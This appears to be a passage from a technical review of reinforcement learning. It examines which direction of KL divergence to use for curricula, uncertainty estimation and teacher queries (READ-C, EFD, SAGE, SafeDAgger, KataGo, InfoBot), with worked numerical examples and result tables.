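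Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove the version for tasks with many steps:

best value − learner's value = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) · τ · D(L(·|s)‖P(·|s))

The values include the entropy bonuses, P is again the soft-optimal policy, and the sum runs over states. The weight d(s) is the share of time the learner spends in state s, with later steps counting less because of the discount factor γ. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the discounted number of steps, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. With that γ and τ = 1, an average divergence of 0.01 nats lowers the learner's value by 1 point.

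The proof extends the argument for a single state. The soft-optimal policy satisfies τ ln P(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here V(s) is the best value obtainable from state s, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and acting soft-optimally afterwards, and both include future bonuses. If the learner chose only its next action and the soft-optimal policy chose the rest, the loss would be τ·D(L‖P) in the current state. But the learner chooses the later actions too, so it also loses τ·D(L‖P) in each later state, discounted by γ per step. Adding these losses gives the formula.

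No such identity holds with the reference first. Reversing READ-C's direction would not be enough to get one, however. The reference would also have to be soft-optimal for the temperature in question, and READ-C's is not. Dividing the Q-values by their norm amounts to using a different temperature in every state. (Bounds on regret without an entropy bonus also exist, and belong with the question of competence.)

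The weight on each state, which is the share of time the learner spends there, also matters. Suppose a learner spends 0.1% of its time in a state where the divergence is 1 nat and 20% in a state where it is 0.1 nats. The second state accounts for twenty times as much lost value, but a method that selects the state with the highest divergence would choose the first.

This is not necessarily a mistake when choosing where to practise. A learner may avoid a useful region because it acts badly there, and the formula gives little weight to states the learner seldom reaches. Mei and colleagues construct an example in which every state leads only back to itself, so the policy in a state never improves unless training starts there. Restarting from neglected states remedies that problem, regardless of how much the learner currently loses in them.

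### Satici's reason for putting the reference first

Satici and colleagues give a reason based on information rather than reward. They want to measure how much the agent's uncertainty would fall if it used the correct policy instead of its own. If "uncertainty" means average surprisal at the reference's actions, that reduction equals the reference-to-learner divergence, D(reference‖learner).

If "uncertainty" means the spread of the agent's own choices, the stated reason is literally true of a learner with no preferences but becomes less accurate as the learner acquires some. Adopting the reference policy would lower B's policy entropy from 1.10 to 0.78 nats. This drop of 0.32 is exactly D(P‖B), because B gives every action the same probability. But adopting the reference policy would raise A's entropy from 0.20 to 0.78, although A's divergence is 1.24.

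Satici and colleagues also say that the measure reflects how inaccurately the agent chooses actions. Their reference-to-learner divergence is the more natural choice if inaccuracy means failing to take actions that the reference would choose, but the learner-to-reference divergence is more natural if it means taking actions that the reference would avoid.

### Measuring a divergence and training on it

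Most of the literature on direction is about which policy a learner ends up with when it is trained to make one of the divergences as small as possible. If the learner can match the reference exactly, both directions lead to the same policy, with a divergence of zero. When the divergence is used as a measurement, however, its value matters while the learner is still far from the reference. READ-C uses it only in this way, training its agent on reward and using the divergence to choose where the agent starts and when a stage of practice ends.

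Chan and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of the two directions for improving a policy from its Q-values. Their reference is a softmax of the learner's current Q-values, so it changes as the learner improves. They proved that the learner's value, including the entropy bonus, rises if and only if the learner-to-reference divergence falls on average over the states that the new policy visits. This result is hard to use directly because the data come from the old policy, so they also proved a version that averages over the old policy's visits, with an allowance that grows with the change in policy.

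Reducing the reference-to-learner divergence gives no such guarantee. Chan and colleagues construct a case in which the old policy almost always takes the good action, but is so close to deterministic that its divergence is very high. The new policy usually takes the bad action but is less deterministic, so its divergence is lower. Learners A and B above show a milder version of this problem. Changing A into B would reduce the reference-to-learner divergence from 1.24 to 0.32 but increase the lost value from 0.58τ to 0.68τ.

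A large enough reduction guarantees improvement. Chan and colleagues tested their condition for how large the reduction must be on random problems with five actions, and at many temperatures it required nearly the largest reduction possible. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller reductions may often work.

Each direction had advantages in their experiments. In one task with two states, staying in the first state earned 1 point per step and staying in the second earned 2, but moving from the first to the second lost 1. The policies were normal distributions over a continuous action. Training on the learner-to-reference divergence was slightly faster and generally ended closer to the best policy, but it sometimes got stuck in a bad policy without an entropy bonus. Its results also varied much more when the program estimated the updates from sampled actions. Training on the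 reference-to-learner divergence was steadier but produced more random policies, which earned less.

That randomness was useful in a maze where a misleading exit paid 1,000 points and the real one, further away, paid 100,000. Over 30 runs, agents trained on the reference-to-learner divergence seemed to explore more, and their success depended somewhat less on the temperature.

Chan and colleagues, however, found no significant differences between the two directions when the agent chose from a fixed list of actions. On standard benchmarks with continuous actions, like the simulated robots Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the differences were minimal. The researchers suggest that the Q-values in these tasks mostly have a single peak, which a normal distribution can match well. These 2021 results come from small networks, but they give reason not to expect a large practical effect from the direction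 alone.

### Do "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe the two directions?

Training on D(reference‖learner) is usually described as mass-covering, because the learner has to give some probability to every action the reference might take. Training on D(learner‖reference) is usually described as mode-seeking, because the learner can concentrate on one mode, or peak, of the reference distribution and ignore the others. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a reference that has two peaks and a learner that can have only one. The mass-covering learner spreads its probability across both peaks and the poor actions between them, while the mode-seeking learner concentrates on one peak.

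*CoDMD* (2026), a study of video generation, gives the exact divergence when the reference is a mixture of separate components and the learner can match only one of them. The learner's divergence from the reference is then −ln w, where w is the matched component's weight. The divergence is lowest when the learner matches the component with the largest weight, and there is no separate penalty for missing the rest.

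The direction affects the final solution only if the learner is too restricted to match its target. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* points out that the two directions can favour different solutions in that case. A softmax over three actions can match (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) exactly, so neither direction leaves out a good action once the divergence is fully minimised.

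The two directions can still differ in speed. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026), on reducing the memory that language models use, gives formulas for how each divergence changes with the inputs to the learner's softmax. These rates agree to a first approximation when the policies are close and differ when they are far apart. For learner A, which neglects the second good action, the initial push towards that action is 0.47 with the reference first and 0.076 with the learner first. Both directions correct the neglect, but the push is about six times weaker at the start in the mode-seeking direction, which puts the learner first.

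The labels "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking" also depend on which policy training adjusts. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) trains two distributions to match each other, using a "forward" and a "reverse" divergence. Both are mass-covering because training adjusts the second distribution in each divergence. The shape of the reference also matters. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), the mode-seeking tendency disappears when the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, and the two directions become equivalent as it approaches uniform. READ-C's converted Q-values are often close to that limit.

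The labels are least reliable when the agent is also maximising reward. Language-model training often combines a reward with a penalty on D(learner‖reference), where the reference is the model before training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the best policy for this objective:

L(a) ∝ P(a) exp(r(a)/τ)

Here τ is the strength of the penalty. The paper concludes that the learner cannot collapse onto a few actions, since every action the reference might take keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but the probability can be tiny. Suppose the reference is again (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. With τ = 0.1, the second action keeps a probability of 27%. With τ = 0.01, it keeps about 1 in 22,000, although its reward is only 0.1 lower than the first action's.

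Penalising D(reference‖learner) instead would leave the second action with a probability of 29% at τ = 0.1 and 4.7% at τ = 0.01. The direction therefore matters when the penalty is weak, but the learner concentrates on the best action either way. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) likewise argues that neither direction prevents a language model from collapsing onto a few strategies.

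Several recent papers attribute mode collapse to something other than the direction of the divergence. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues state their view in the title of a 2026 conference paper, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the divergence penalty only counteracts. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that common outcomes lose their advantage. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to a weak penalty combined with a model that cannot reach the ideal distribution, a restriction the textbook account also assumes.

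The mode-seeking account still has defenders. *ARMOR* (2026) reports both directions for language models trained with a penalty on D(learner‖reference). Strengthening the penalty sharply reduced that divergence, but D(reference‖learner) fell much more slowly. The paper's explanation is that the models had dropped some of the reference's useful lines of reasoning, and it attributes this to mode-seeking. The calculation above suggests that the reward could produce much of the same effect. Whatever the cause, monitoring only the penalised direction would have hidden most of the loss. (How distillation methods choose or mix directions is a matter for the discussion of language models.)

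The same precaution would need little extra computation in READ-C, which already has both sets of probabilities when it uses a teacher. A single score in either direction cannot distinguish a neglected action from one that the reference avoids. Together, learner A's scores of 1.24 and 0.58 indicate a neglected action, while learner B's scores of 0.32 and 0.68 indicate an action that the reference avoids.

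## Does the divergence measure uncertainty or error?

Satici and colleagues present the divergence as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, meaning what the learner doesn't know, but also as a sign that its policy is suboptimal. An untrained learner usually lacks knowledge and acts suboptimally, so the two descriptions often apply to the same states. In states where they differ, the divergence measures the policy's error rather than the learner's uncertainty.

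### A learner that is confident and wrong

Suppose a state has three actions and the reference takes them with probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.

| Learner | Action probabilities | Policy entropy | D(reference‖learner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.20 | 3.64 |

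The last figure is 0.96 ln(0.96/0.02) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.96) = 3.72 − 0.08 = 3.64 nats. The wrong learner has four times the divergence of the undecided one, but its entropy is as low as the correct learner's. Its mistake can be detected only by comparing its action probabilities with the reference policy's.

READ-C's conversion of Q-values shrinks these numbers without changing their order. With three actions, it gives the most likely action a probability of at most 63%. At that limit, the wrong learner scores 0.54 nats and the undecided learner scores 0.18. The dissertation's sorting step reverses the order by reducing the wrong learner's score to zero while leaving the undecided learner's at 0.18.

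An untrained learner can also have zero divergence. In the start square of the small grid, a learner that has never tried either route may choose each half the time, as the reference does. More generally, a learner that gives n actions equal probability has a divergence of ln n minus the reference's entropy. This learner is equally uninformed in every state, but its divergence is highest where the reference most strongly favors some actions over others.

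The word "epistemic" is partly defensible because, if the reference is sound, practice can usually remove a learner's mistakes as well as its ignorance. In its test tasks, READ-C seems to measure error that practice could remove. In all of these tasks, however, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Satici and colleagues say that READ-C doesn't require this, but their experiments cannot show how well the score separates lack of knowledge from chance.

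### Action probabilities as beliefs

The best argument that the divergence measures uncertainty rests on treating the learner's action probabilities as beliefs about which action is best. Satici suggests this interpretation by describing each probability as the likelihood that the agent selects that action as optimal.

Beliefs of this kind can be scored once the best action, a*, is known. The logarithmic score penalizes the learner by −ln L(a*), where L(a*) is the probability the learner gave to that action. If each action a is in fact best with probability P(a), the average penalty is the cross-entropy of P and L. This is lowest when L = P, so the learner does best on average by stating the correct probabilities. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. The average penalty exceeds its minimum by D(P‖L), the reference-to-learner divergence.

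*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, 2026) gives the example of a submersible that searches for treasure and must turn either left, through strong, random currents, or right. It has reached the treasure on 90 of its 100 dives to the left and on its only dive to the right. The left route involves mostly aleatoric uncertainty, because its success rate is well known but the result of any one dive is not. The right route involves high epistemic uncertainty, because one dive provides little evidence about its success rate.

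We can use Zanger's figures to calculate how likely each route is to be the better one. Suppose that, before any dives, every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely for both routes. After one successful dive to the right, the probability that the right route's success rate is below x is x². Averaging x² over the left route's possible success rates, weighted by their probability, gives (91 × 92)/(102 × 103) = 0.80, so the left route has an 80% chance of being better.

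*Thompson sampling*, a method for balancing exploration and reward, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. If turning right has a 20% chance of being best, the method turns right 20% of the time. Its action probabilities match its beliefs about which action is best, so the divergence can be read as a measure of uncertainty.

Now suppose the reference always takes the better route. The learner's divergence is −ln 0.80 = 0.22 nats if that is the left route and −ln 0.20 = 1.61 nats if it is the right. By the learner's beliefs, the expected divergence is 0.80 × 0.22 + 0.20 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats, which equals its policy entropy. This holds for any number of actions. If a learner's beliefs are well calibrated, so that actions it considers 80% likely to be best are best 80% of the time, its average entropy equals its average divergence from a reference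 that always takes the best action. An average divergence well above the average entropy would be a sign of overconfidence.

A similar result supports Satici and colleagues' statement that the divergence measures how much uncertainty the agent would lose by adopting the correct policy. Suppose the submersible makes another dive and updates its beliefs from L to L′. It cannot predict which way the new evidence will push them, so the possible values of L′ average out to L. It follows that

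expected D(L′‖L) = entropy of L − expected entropy of L′

The right-hand side is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the best action. Information-directed sampling, introduced by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy, weighs this reduction against the expected loss of reward from taking an action. The better-informed distribution comes first in the divergence, as it does in READ-C. But the equality holds only on average. A single surprising dive could leave the submersible less certain than before, and the divergence would still be positive.

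### When the probabilities are not beliefs

READ-C's learner stores one estimated Q-value per action. It doesn't store how much data each estimate rests on or how likely each action is to be best. Suppose the submersible gets 1 point for reaching the treasure and 0 otherwise, and its Q-values equal its average results so far, 0.9 for left and 1.0 for right. READ-C's conversion then gives the right turn a probability of 52%. If the submersible had made 1,000 successful dives to the right instead of one, the Q-values and the 52% would be the same, but the probability that the right route is better would have risen from 20% to near certainty.

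Exploration can also make an agent's choices vary more than its uncertainty alone would. In the parking task, the standard deviation may be large because the agent is still exploring, even if its mean is already right. An entropy bonus has a similar effect. If an agent knows for certain that one action earns 1 point and another earns nothing, the soft-optimal policy with a temperature of 1 still takes the worse action 27% of the time.

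Some tasks have no single best action for an agent to be uncertain about. In rock–paper–scissors, the safest strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time. An agent that has mastered the game therefore has the highest possible policy entropy for three actions, 1.10 nats, even though it has nothing left to learn. Its divergence from a reference policy that uses the same strategy is zero, so here the divergence reflects the agent's skill better than entropy does.

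### What falling entropy does and does not show

An agent can lower its policy entropy without getting better at its task. This is a drawback of using entropy instead of the divergence, although entropy needs no reference policy and takes almost no compute.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems and rewarded them for confidence instead of correct answers. One of their rewards, self-certainty, is the average of D(uniform‖model) over the tokens of an answer. This is the divergence READ-C uses, but the reference carries no information about the answer, and the model is trained to increase the divergence. Both confident learners in the first table above would receive the same self-certainty reward, 1.52 nats, although one of them is wrong.

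Most of the base models (models without further training to follow instructions) improved for about 20 training steps and then declined, some to below their starting level. Much of the early gain came from following instructions better, and reasoning improved only slightly. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a change of direction or a further step in an argument, became less frequent. The Qwen2.5-Math family kept improving throughout, so rewarding confidence is not always harmful. The main experiments used small models, with up to four billion parameters, and the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

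Entropy and performance are more closely related when something outside the model checks the answers. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on training with verified rewards, in which performance R rose as entropy H fell, roughly following R = −a·exp(H) + b, where a and b are constants. These rewards discourage a model from becoming confident in wrong answers.

Entropy can also rise during learning. Smaldino (2018), in *Does Learning Imply a Decrease in the Entropy of Behavior?*, followed a simulated robot as it learned to move around a small arena. The entropy of its moves fell at first, then rose when the robot replaced an about-face with a left turn in one situation. The new rule was as definite as the old one, but it led the robot into more varied situations and lowered its total reward. This single trial of 502 moves is only an illustration, but it shows that the variety of an agent's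 behaviour over a whole run is different from its policy entropy in a given state.

### Disagreement among several models

Zanger describes another approach to epistemic uncertainty, which is to check whether several models that fit the same data make different predictions. For example, several networks trained to predict the half-lives of materials found on Earth may all fit the known data well but disagree about a new material from an asteroid. More measurements of that material would reduce the disagreement.

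The committee measure from active learning applies this idea to probabilities. With Lᵢ for each member's distribution and M for their mean, it is

average D(Lᵢ‖M) = entropy of M − average entropy of Lᵢ

The mean distribution can be spread out because each member's distribution is spread out or because the members put most of their probability on different actions. The formula subtracts the spread within the members' distributions and leaves the disagreement between them. In the next table, three policies form a committee and the reference is again (0.96, 0.02, 0.02).

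| Committee | Entropy of the mean | Disagreement | D(reference‖mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All undecided | 1.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Each confident in a different action | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All confident in the same wrong action | 0.20 | 0 | 3.64 |

Disagreement is the only one of the three measures that distinguishes the first two committees. It is the most direct evidence of epistemic uncertainty, because more data should make the second committee's members agree. But it doesn't detect the mistake shared by the third committee's members, and it is zero for the first committee even if its members are undecided only because they haven't been trained.

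The members of an ensemble therefore have to differ enough to show what the data leave undetermined. Zanger found that small ensembles whose members represented possible returns in different ways explored difficult environments better than larger ensembles. Ensembles need a lot of computation, which grows in proportion to the number of models. One alternative that needs less is random network distillation, which trains a single network to imitate another network with fixed random weights and treats a large error as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Zanger proves that, for idealised networks of infinite width, this error is equivalent to the variance of an ensemble's predictions.

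A signal of this kind can direct an agent to unexplored places. In the simplest version of Zanger's underwater task, the submersible descends 25 rows and finds the treasure only if it turns right at every row. Random choices would succeed about once in thirty million dives. An agent that records its dives, returns to states with untried actions and tries one of them should find the treasure within a few hundred dives.

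READ-C could also speed up this search, since a restart near the bottom would leave the agent few turns to guess. But its teacher variant would need a teacher that had already found the treasure. READ-C also cannot choose a starting point in a region the agent has never reached, where epistemic uncertainty is likely to be greatest.

### Skipping rewards when entropy is low

Satici's dissertation includes a second method, EFD (Entropy based Feedback Diminution), which uses entropy without a reference policy. It is for tasks in which rewards are hard to obtain, for example because a person has to provide them. The agent trains a model of the rewards it has received. It uses the model's prediction when its confidence is high and obtains the real reward when its confidence is low. Satici decided against relative entropy here because it would make the agent depend on a teacher, and estimating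 the divergence without one at every step would be inefficient.

The confidence formula is

C = g(n) × 2 / [1/(1 − H_A) + 1/(1 − H_R)]

H_A is the entropy of the agent's policy and H_R is the entropy of the reward model's prediction, both scaled between 0 and 1. The fraction is the harmonic mean of the two confidences, 1 − H_A and 1 − H_R, which stays close to the lower one. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.32, while their ordinary average is 0.5. The agent requests a real reward when C is 0.25 or less. A simpler version of EFD uses only the policy's confidence.

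The factor g(n) decays with n, the number of steps since the last real reward. Satici added it because entropy can indicate confidence when the agent is wrong. Such an agent might skip one reward after another and never receive the information that would correct it. The decay is either exponential, e^(−n/2), or hyperbolic, 1/(1 + n). With either formula, even full confidence falls to 0.25 or below after three steps without a real reward, so the agent has to ask for at least every fourth reward.

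Misplaced confidence is especially likely in tasks with a fixed list of actions, because the pseudocode computes H_A by applying a softmax to the raw Q-values, without the L2 norm that READ-C uses. If one of four actions has a Q-value 5 points higher than the others, the policy's confidence is 0.91. In Key-Lock, where opening the lock earns 1,000 points, an estimation error of 5 points would be small. Without the norm, the confidence measure depends on the scale of the Q-values, although Satici says that it doesn't. But adding the norm would make confidence too low. With four actions, C could never exceed 0.21, even with a perfectly certain reward model, and the agent would never skip a reward.

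Satici tested EFD on Key-Lock, the parking task and Fetch-Push, in which a robot arm pushes a block to a target. The next table gives the median of the highest scores and the number of real rewards needed to reach them. Both EFD columns show results from using the policy and the reward model together.

| Task | Standard method | EFD without decay | EFD with hyperbolic decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-Lock (25 runs) | 996 with 226,000 rewards | 997 with 116,000 | 967 with 123,000 |
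| Parking (25 runs) | −5.53 with 431,000 | −9.15 with 27,000 | −5.51 with 101,000 |
| Fetch-Push (5 runs) | −9.7 with 961,000 | under 20% success | −9.0 with 216,000 |

Without decay, EFD worked well in Key-Lock but failed in the other two tasks. In the parking task, the agent requested very few rewards and settled on a poor policy, as one would expect if it were confident but wrong. A similar failure occurred in Key-Lock when the reward model was large. Satici argues that the model overfitted the earliest rewards and became overconfident, so the agent requested too few new rewards.

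With hyperbolic decay, EFD matched or nearly matched the standard method's score in all three tasks with far fewer rewards. It is less clear how much of this reduction came from entropy. The decay term alone would make the agent request every fourth reward, regardless of its confidence. Satici tested this fixed schedule in Key-Lock, where it scored 900 with 180,000 rewards. EFD with hyperbolic decay did clearly better, scoring 967 with 123,000 rewards, so entropy helped there. The advantage was smaller with exponential decay, which scored 977 with 165,000 rewards. An agent using random entropy values scored only 847 with 280,000 rewards.

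The dissertation reports no fixed schedule for the other two tasks. EFD saved 77% of the rewards in the parking task and 78% in Fetch-Push. A fixed schedule would save 75% if learning took the same number of steps, so these two results provide little evidence about the value of entropy.

The policy's entropy was also a poor guide on its own. In Key-Lock, the version that used neither the reward model's entropy nor a decay term scored only 659 and needed 233,000 rewards, slightly more than the standard method needed. Satici concludes that the agent has to consider both entropies. Satici also used EFD to assign staff to collect samples in a simulated outbreak of African swine fever. In most conditions, EFD needed about a third fewer people than a simple search method, but its difference from ordinary reinforcement learning was mostly within the margin of error.

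### Asking a teacher when entropy is high

Entropy can also determine when an agent asks for advice. In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026) trained small agents with help from a large vision-language model, which is slow and expensive to consult. In their method, SAGE, the agent asks for help when its policy entropy, divided by the maximum possible entropy, exceeds a fixed threshold. The agent takes the action the model suggests and trains to imitate it. After training, the agent acts without the model.

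In six test environments, SAGE consulted the teacher on 1.2% to 13.3% of training steps, mostly early on, when entropy was high. The next table gives the average of the best returns from three runs in four of these environments.

| Environment | No teacher | Teacher acting alone | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CardMaze (matching card suits) | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| GoToDoor (finding a door) | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.147 |
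| Fetch (collecting an object) | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 |
| LavaGap (crossing lava) | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 |

In CardMaze, the agent solved a task that its teacher could not solve alone. The reward requires five correct answers in a row, so a teacher can be right often enough to help and still never earn it. In LavaGap, the agent already succeeded without a teacher, and adding one made it perform worse.

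The LavaGap result points to a weakness of entropy as a trigger for asking for help. High entropy indicates that the agent is undecided, but not whether the teacher knows better. Bonetta and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that entropy may be high because several actions are good. They also warn that imitating a wrong suggestion can make the agent confident in it, which lowers its entropy and makes it less likely to ask for help in similar states. To reduce this risk, SAGE gives more weight to suggestions that seem to lead to higher rewards, but this brought no consistent benefit in their tests.

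The main comparisons are with agents that consult the teacher at every step or never. They show that occasional advice can be enough, but only a comparison with advice at random moments could show that entropy is a good signal for when to ask. Most of the benefit also depended on imitation. When the agent followed the teacher's advice during training without learning to imitate it, returns collapsed in every environment, even with a rule-based teacher designed to give correct advice.

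Replacing entropy with the reference-to-learner divergence would help detect when an agent is confident but wrong, provided the teacher is right. But the agent would then need the teacher's action probabilities in every state just to decide whether to ask for advice, a requirement SAGE is designed to avoid.

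## Where does the reference policy come from, and what if it is wrong?

A good reference policy usually already solves the task, which leaves little reason to train a learner. Methods that use the divergence avoid this problem in different ways. Some use a teacher that nobody can copy, some predict the divergence from a smaller task, and some search ahead to improve the learner's own choices. Others compare the learner with a policy that isn't meant to be better. A high divergence means something different in each case, even though the formula is the same.

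### A trained teacher

READ-C-TD doesn't avoid the circularity, because Satici and colleagues train the teacher to convergence on the target task, without a curriculum to speed it up, before the learner starts. They acknowledge that READ-C-SA, the variant with a predictor, is much faster if the teacher has to start from scratch.

The paper justifies the teacher variant with the example of a model on a remote server, such as a commercial language model. Users may be able to query the model but not copy its weights, for reasons of privacy, security or copyright. READ-C-TD needs the teacher's output only at a sample of the states the learner has visited, and one query per state is enough because the teacher doesn't change. If the service returned only its chosen action, a*, users could still compute a cruder version of the score, −ln L(a*).

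The learner could also use the same answers to imitate the teacher directly, as in the distillation of deep Q-networks. Satici and colleagues compare READ-C with other curricula and with ordinary training, but not with imitation, so it is unclear whether choosing practice states is the best use of a remote teacher. READ-C has one advantage over imitation because its learner trains on reward, so a poor teacher can waste the learner's practice but does not limit how good the learner can become.

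Divergence from a trained teacher measures disagreement with one particular solution. As the small grid showed, even a good teacher may act badly in states it rarely visits. By the end of training, these agents explore on only 1% of moves, so a teacher's Q-values in those states may date from its early, mostly random exploration.

### A predictor trained on a smaller task

READ-C-SA only needs a solution to a smaller version of the task. For Key-Lock, the smaller version is a 10 × 10 grid instead of 20 × 20. For parking, it is a car park with 8 spaces instead of 30, and the car starts half as far away.

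Satici and colleagues first train a teacher on the smaller task. They then train a learner on the same task, save a copy of it, and train it further, which gives them two checkpoints. At each visited state they record the policy entropy at both checkpoints, the relative entropy between the two, the Q-values at both, and the number of visits (which the pseudocode omits). They use the teacher to compute the true divergence at each state, which the predictor has to learn.

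The predictor is a gradient-boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The first tree gives a rough prediction based on a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the later checkpoint's entropy is above a certain value. Each new tree fits the errors left by the trees before it.

In the target task, the learner trains for 40,000 steps, saves a copy of itself and trains for another 15,000. The predictor takes the same features from these two checkpoints and estimates the divergence at each sampled state. The learner keeps what it learned in the extra 15,000 steps, so they are not wasted.

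The predictor can transfer because its inputs describe the learner rather than the map. Satici and colleagues say that the inputs don't depend on the dimensions of the state or the action. This is true of the entropies but only partly true of the Q-values, because a list of Q-values has one entry per action and the values depend on distance from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward keeps 83% of its value over the longest direct route on the small grid (18 moves) and 68% over the longest on the large grid (38 moves). The predictor may therefore receive Q-values unlike any in its training data, and decision trees extrapolate poorly.

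Satici compared several predictors on the same Key-Lock data.

| Predictor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.0020 |
| Linear regression | 0.0027 |
| Random forest | 0.0028 |
| Always predicting the mean | 0.012 |
| Uniform random guesses | 0.073 |

The error from always predicting the mean equals the variance of the true divergence. Gradient boosting removes about 83% of this error and linear regression about 78%, so most of the predictable variation is linear. The typical error is the square root of 0.0020, or about 0.045. If these figures are in nats, that is about as large as the divergence of 0.046 in the earlier example of a learner that doesn't know about the pit beside it. Average error is also a poor measure of how well the predictor identifies the highest divergence, which READ-C needs.

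The predictor also changes what the score measures. A model that minimises squared error learns the average divergence among states with similar features. Suppose a learner is confident in two states but right in only one, and its policy has stopped changing in both. Its entropy is low and its checkpoints agree in both states, so the predictor gives them the same score unless their Q-values or visits differ. Comparing the learner with a teacher would reveal the mistake. READ-C-SA's estimate is therefore closer to a measure of uncertainty than READ-C-TD's divergence, but it loses much of the advantage of having a reference.

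This loss did not seem to hurt training in Key-Lock, where the predictor variant did slightly better than the teacher variant. Satici and colleagues suggest that a predictor trained on a simple task captures the more relevant parts of the agent's uncertainty. If so, the exact divergence may not be the best guide to where practice helps (see the section on training results).

### Predicting when a driver would disagree

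An earlier method also learned to predict disagreement, but on the target task itself. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) trained a neural network to steer a simulated car from camera images. The reference was a hand-written controller that had access to the cars' exact positions and speeds. It stood in for a human driver, whose time is expensive.

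A learner trained only on recordings of a good driver gets no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger lets the learner drive and queries the reference policy for the correct action in every state the learner reaches. This takes many queries. Zhang and Cho's extension, SafeDAgger, adds a second network, the safety policy, which predicts whether the learner is about to deviate from the reference.

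The safety policy takes its input from a late layer of the learner's driving network and is trained on states the reference has already labelled. Steering angles run from −1 to 1, and a state counts as unsafe if the learner's angle differs from the reference's by more than 0.05 (a squared difference of 0.0025). This threshold labelled about a fifth of the initial examples unsafe. When the safety policy predicts a deviation this large, the reference takes over the driving, and the state is added to the learner's training data. Both networks are then retrained.

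If two drivers are equally consistent, the formula for normal distributions reduces to its third term, so Zhang and Cho's measure is proportional to the divergence. With σ = 0.1, their threshold would correspond to a divergence of 0.125 nats.

The cars drove on three tracks that neither network had seen, for up to three laps each. Trained only on recordings, the learner completed every lap if the safety policy could hand control to the reference policy, which it did 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly by itself. It improved much faster than a learner trained with DAgger on the same number of examples, chosen at random from those DAgger collected. Choosing examples by predicted disagreement therefore seems to have helped, at least in this simulator.

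SafeDAgger's predictor has an easier problem than READ-C-SA's. It is used on the same task it was trained on, makes only a yes-or-no prediction, and receives new data from the reference policy in each round, so it can adjust as the learner improves. READ-C-SA never queries a reference policy on the target task, and errors in its predictor go uncorrected.

### Searching ahead

In a game with known rules, a program can use its own policy to produce a better one, which then serves as the reference. Go programs commonly use a neural network that gives each legal move a probability. A search then tries out continuations, spends more time on promising moves, and counts how often it explored each one. Dividing each move's count by the total gives a new policy, which is usually stronger than the network's own because it accounts for what happens later in the game. The network then trains to predict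 this new policy.

The Go program KataGo uses a technique called policy surprise weighting, which gives a position more weight in training if the divergence between the search result and the network's prediction was large.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If the search ends with 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, D(search‖network) is 0.007 nats. If the search shows that the third move wins and ends with 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the divergence is 1.93 nats. One possible rule splits half of the training weight equally among positions and the other half in proportion to divergence. With nine positions at the first divergence and one at the second, the one would get about ten times the weight of each of the others. The equal half ensures that the network keeps training on ordinary positions. READ-C has no such minimum, since it restarts from the single state or cluster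 with the highest score.

Here the divergence measures how much looking ahead changed the program's choice. The game doesn't have to be solved first, and the reference improves along with the network. But the program needs the rules or an accurate simulator, and the search depends on the network for guidance. If the network gives the winning move a tiny probability, a short search may never try it. The divergence could then be close to zero even though both policies are wrong.

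### A reference with less information

The reference can also have less information than the learner by design. In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) trained agents whose goal changed from one episode to the next. They compared each agent's policy with a default policy, which is the agent's own policy averaged over all possible goals. This default represents how the agent would act without information about the goal.

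In a T-shaped maze, for example, the agent starts at the bottom and the goal is at either end of the top. In the corridor, the agent goes forward whatever the goal, so the divergence is zero. At the junction, an agent that knows the goal always turns toward it, while the default turns each way half the time. D(learner‖default) is therefore ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Goyal and colleagues call places like this junction *decision states*.

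Averaged over the goals, this divergence has the same formula as the committee measure from active learning, with one policy per goal instead of one per committee member. But the divergence at the junction is still 0.69 nats after the agent has mastered the maze, because it measures how much knowing the goal changes the agent's choice of action, whether or not the agent is uncertain or wrong there. A method that restarted training at the state with the highest divergence would therefore keep returning to the junction long after the agent had nothing left to learn there.

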